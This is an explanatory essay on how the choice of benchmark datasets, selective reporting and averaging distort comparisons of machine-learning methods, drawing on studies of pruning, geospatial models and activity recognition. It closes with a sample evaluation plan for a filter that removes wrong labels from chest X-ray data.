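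Research on network pruning relies on toy data and also lacks a shared benchmark. Pruning removes weights from a trained network to make it smaller or faster. *What Is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz et al., 2020) collected results from 81 papers and found 49 datasets, 132 network designs and 195 combinations of the two. The most common combination, the VGG-16 network on ImageNet, appeared in only 22 papers (27%). Three of the six most common combinations used MNIST, each with a different small network. About a quarter of the papers compared their method with no other pruning method, and another quarter compared it with only one.

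Both problems can occur together. Suppose ten papers each test on MNIST and on two datasets that nobody else uses. MNIST then accounts for a third of all dataset uses, which looks like heavy concentration. But any two of the papers share only MNIST, on which nearly every method scores about 99%.

Testing methods on the same dataset doesn't always make the comparison fair either. Blalock and colleagues pruned more than 800 networks to compare several simple rules for choosing which weights to remove. On CIFAR-10, one rule consistently beat another with a VGG network but consistently lost to it with a ResNet. In one setting, changing only the random seed moved accuracy from 88% to 61%. On ImageNet, the better rule depended on whether the pruned networks were matched for size or for speed.

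Research on satellite imagery has a similar problem on a larger scale. In *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 152 papers on networks trained on large collections of satellite or aerial images and then used for tasks such as mapping crops or floods. The papers used 401 benchmarks, and the top three made up only 10.6% of 1,046 evaluations. That is still about 37 evaluations per benchmark, so perhaps a quarter of the papers used each one, a share similar to that of the leading combination in pruning. But 50 of the 143 papers that Corley and colleagues could check (35%) used none of the ten most popular benchmarks. The most popular was EuroSAT, on which most of the networks in the earlier ImageNet comparison scored over 99%.

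Papers that test the same model on the same benchmark can also report different scores. Corley and colleagues found 252 cases in which at least two papers did this with what seemed to be the same procedure. The median difference was 0.1 points, perhaps partly because researchers copy each other's scores, but in 47 cases it was at least 5 points, and in 18 it was at least 10. Two papers gave one model scores of 30.1 and 62.2 out of 100 for outlining cashew plantations. The researchers may have attached different final layers to the model, but the papers don't give enough detail to tell.

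### How the selection changes the winner

Someone who reads a paper with results on four datasets has to trust that another four would have given a similar answer. *The Benchmark Lottery* tested this with about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. Across the 70 ways to choose four of the eight tasks, six different models ranked first, and the top three places were filled in almost 60 different ways.

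The same study compared 32 models on VTAB, a collection of 19 image tasks that includes CIFAR-100, satellite pictures and medical scans. The rankings on single tasks had an average correlation of about 0.6 with the overall ranking, and for some tasks the correlation was negative. These figures don't show how far apart the models were, so some of the changes in rank may be between models that performed almost equally well.

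Researchers who choose their datasets after seeing the results can exploit this instability. Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, ran 13 forecasting methods on a varied set of standard datasets and looked for the selection that most favoured each method. With four datasets, a typical number in that field, six methods could come first and ten could make the top three. Ten could still make the top three with six datasets, although the risk of naming the wrong method as best was about 40% lower with six datasets than with three.

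Even a worthless method can look good on many datasets if researchers choose which results to report. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) describes a mock method that deletes the first quarter of every data series before comparing it with others. The method beat the ordinary comparison on all 20 datasets that its creators chose to report, but it did badly on the full archive.

### Sixteen networks on 29 datasets

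These studies show what selective reporting could do, but not how often it happens. *HARENA*, the study of activity recognition mentioned earlier, provides some evidence that it may be less common than critics fear. It trained 16 neural-network designs from earlier publications on 29 datasets of movements recorded with phones, watches and other sensors. Thirteen of the 16 publications had used the same dataset, Opportunity, while 14 of the 29 datasets appeared in none of them.

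If the inventors had picked datasets that suited their designs, each design should have done better on those datasets, relative to its rivals, than on the rest. Eight did better and eight did worse. When the networks received two seconds of data at a time instead of three, six did better and ten worse. The designs' ranking on the 14 unused datasets also matched their ranking on the other 15 about as closely as rankings on two random groups of datasets would match. The inventors may have tried other datasets without reporting them, so these results don't entirely rule out that they picked favorable ones.

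Yet *HARENA* also found that datasets chosen in good faith can give the wrong winner. It repeatedly drew two separate groups of datasets at random and compared the resulting rankings of the 17 strongest methods, including the random forest, an older method. It measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs of methods in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. If there are no ties, the two rankings disagree on the order of $(1-\tau)/2$ of the pairs.

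| Datasets in each group | Median $\tau$ | Pairs that change places |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | About 40% |
| 5 | 0.52 | 24% |
| 10 | 0.63 | About 19% |
| 14 | 0.68 | 16% |

Most of the improvement comes from the first few extra datasets. The oldest network came first overall, but the eight best designs had average scores within 2.5 points of each other, so many of the remaining changes are also unimportant in practice.

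The type of data mattered as well as the amount. Random forests had an average rank of about 13 on datasets with few sensor channels and 6 on those with many. A developer of a simple step counter would learn more from a few datasets with similar sensors than from an average over all 29.

The networks scored a median of 15 points lower on people who weren't in the training data than on people who were. This drop was about three times the typical spread between network designs. Datasets with more participants didn't have smaller drops, so variety in the recording conditions probably matters more than the number of people.

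Such broad tests require a lot of computation. *HARENA*'s procedure takes 10,564 training runs, even though it tests people in groups to save time and uses only one random seed. *HARENA* also used the same training settings for all the deep networks, which makes the comparison even-handed but may have put some designs at a disadvantage.

### Averages over many datasets

Researchers who test on many datasets usually report an average, which can hide where an improvement came from. Suppose a new method gains 12 points on one dataset and loses 1 point on each of nine others. Its average rises by 0.3 points, so it ranks first even though it does worse on nine of the ten datasets, and removing the one dataset where it gained would reverse the result.

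Oh (2026), in *Position*, checked for such cases among the top models on ten public leaderboards. For each pair of models, Oh asked whether the gap was more than a fifth of its standard deviation across datasets, whether the leader won on more than 60% of the datasets, and whether more than 20% of the datasets would have to be removed to reverse the order. More than half of the comparisons failed at least one check. This doesn't mean that half of all claimed advances are false, because failing one check was enough and closely matched models ought to fail. On MMLU, a test with questions from 57 subjects, the failure rate was about the same with seven subjects as with all 57.

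Adding more varied datasets can even make an overall ranking less stable. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat tasks as voters and models as candidates in an election. If model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on a third, A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. If the ranking then gains two weak models that lose to both on the first two tasks but fall between B and A on the third, A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2. B stays at 1.67 and takes the lead, although neither A nor B has changed.

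Their research group, Social Foundations of Computation, reports that across 18 collections of tasks, the more the rankings differed between tasks, the more such irrelevant changes affected the result. Publishing separate scores for each dataset avoids this problem, but then there may be no single winner.

### Remedies in use

Researchers seem to test on more datasets than they used to. In activity recognition, the number per study rose from two for the early networks to 16 for one published in 2026. Kohli, Feurer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Quantifying the Effect of Datasets for Benchmarking*, found that 7% of recent papers on neural networks for tabular data used just one dataset in their main experiments. An earlier survey of papers from 2008 to 2010 put the figure at 25.5%, though it covered a different mixture of topics.

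Additional datasets are not always more realistic. Half of the 187 datasets that Kohli and colleagues collected were more than 20 years old. The collection also included MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, presented as tables with a column for each pixel.

Shared suites of datasets from real applications are meant to test methods on varied data while keeping results comparable. WILDS, for example, includes tumour images from several hospitals and wildlife photographs from many cameras, and tests networks on images from hospitals and cameras not used in training. Good figures on how widely it is used are hard to find. Satellite imagery has the suites GEO-Bench and PANGAEA, but researchers have not settled on a common set of tests. Corley and colleagues think a suite also needs a single testing program that everyone runs, like the one language-model researchers have, because two teams can use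 the same images and still measure different things.

Dataset repositories can help researchers find less familiar data and avoid faulty copies. According to *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking*, several versions of Iris, a famous table of flower measurements, circulated for years with different numbers. Many papers on a dataset of liver tests used the wrong column as the one to predict. Repositories can number each version, explain each column and post a warning when a dataset is withdrawn, as Papers With Code did for the larger collection that CIFAR was drawn from.

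Warnings and corrections don't always change which datasets people use. The repository at the University of California, Irvine, has had a corrected version of its German Credit dataset since 2019, but researchers have continued to use the faulty original. Kohli and colleagues found German Credit in five of the collections they examined and listed it among the datasets that nobody should use any more.

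A less demanding remedy is to test each method on a small common core of datasets plus data from its intended use. The core lets readers compare methods, and the other data shows whether a method does its job. Corley and colleagues recommend this for satellite imagery. They suggest that reviewers look for at least three core benchmarks, at least three complete runs where feasible, and a label on each competing method's score showing whether the researchers copied it or measured it themselves. The proposal dates from May 2026, so it is too early to judge its uptake. In 2020, Blalock and colleagues gave similar advice for pruning, recommending tests on at least three combinations of dataset and network and adding that "MNIST and toy models do not count".

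### A test plan for a label filter

An inventor might write a program that looks for wrong labels in a hospital's chest X-rays and removes those images before a network trains on the rest. The inventor wants to claim that the program helps the network find diseases, including rare ones, at hospitals with few reliable labels. The inventor should choose the datasets before seeing any results and report the results on every one.

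| Data | What it tests | Claim that a good result would support |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with random wrong labels | Whether the program works at all | It finds random mistakes in simple, balanced images |
| CIFAR-10N | Mistakes by crowd workers | It also finds human mistakes in such images |
| PathMNIST with added mistakes on ambiguous images, once balanced and once with a class ratio of 100 to 1 | Whether it spares rare classes | It copes with these mistakes in tissue images up to that ratio |
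| CheXpert | Mistakes by software that reads medical reports | It improves training on this X-ray collection |
| DRTiD | Mistakes by community health workers | Its benefit extends to another type of medical image |
| X-rays from two hospitals that had no part in its development | The intended use | It helps at these hospitals, and probably at similar ones |

At each of the two hospitals, the network would train on existing labels, and radiologists would label the test images. No patient should appear in both the training and test sets. Otherwise, the network could score higher by recognising a patient's anatomy, much as activity-recognition networks do better on people whose data they were trained on.

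Where the wrong labels are known, the inventor should count how many the filter finds and how many correct ones it discards, separately for each class. A filter can be right about most of the labels it removes and still discard most of the correct ones for a rare disease. Suppose it removes 2,000 labels from 20,000 images, and 1,700 of them are wrong. If 240 of the 300 correct labels it discarded belong to a disease with only 320 correctly labelled images, the network has lost three quarters of its useful examples of that disease. For the trained network, the main result should be recall for each disease at a fixed false-alarm rate, along with precision at the disease's prevalence in the hospital.

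The baselines for the filter should be ordinary training, SCE (which beat ordinary training on all three medical datasets with real mistakes described earlier) and the simple detector that averages a network's predictions over training. Every method should get the same number of attempts at finding good settings. The inventor should not use expert labels to choose settings for any method unless willing to require such labels from every hospital that uses the filter.

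One control is to remove as many images from each class as the filter does, but at random. If this helps as much as the filter, the benefit comes from changing the size or balance of the classes rather than from finding mistakes. Where the mistakes are known, a second control is a perfect filter, which removes every wrong label and no correct ones. If average recall is 70% with no filter, 80% with the perfect filter and 77% with the new one, the new filter has achieved 70% of the possible gain. If the perfect filter doesn't help, the dataset can't be used to test whether filtering works. The inventor should also run the new filter on clean labels, to see how much damage it does when there are no mistakes to find.

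Ten runs per method would be reasonable, with the same ten random seeds for each, and the paper should report the average and the spread. More runs can't make up for too few patients. If the test includes 50 people with a rare disease and the network finds 80% of them, the standard error is about 5.7 percentage points. With 200 people, it is about 2.8 points. An improvement of three points would be hard to establish with either number of patients, although testing both methods on the same patients helps.

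The plan compares five approaches (ordinary training, random removal, the filter and two competing methods) on eight datasets, counting the two versions of PathMNIST and the two hospitals separately. Ten runs of each approach on each dataset make 400 training runs, before any tuning or further controls. A small team could do only three runs on CheXpert, by far the largest of the public datasets, as long as it makes no claims about small differences there.

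The results may well conflict. If the filter improves recall for common diseases at both hospitals but lowers it for rare ones, the inventor can recommend it only for the common ones. If it succeeds on CheXpert but fails at the hospitals, the inventor should limit the claim to CheXpert, however good the CIFAR-10 scores are.
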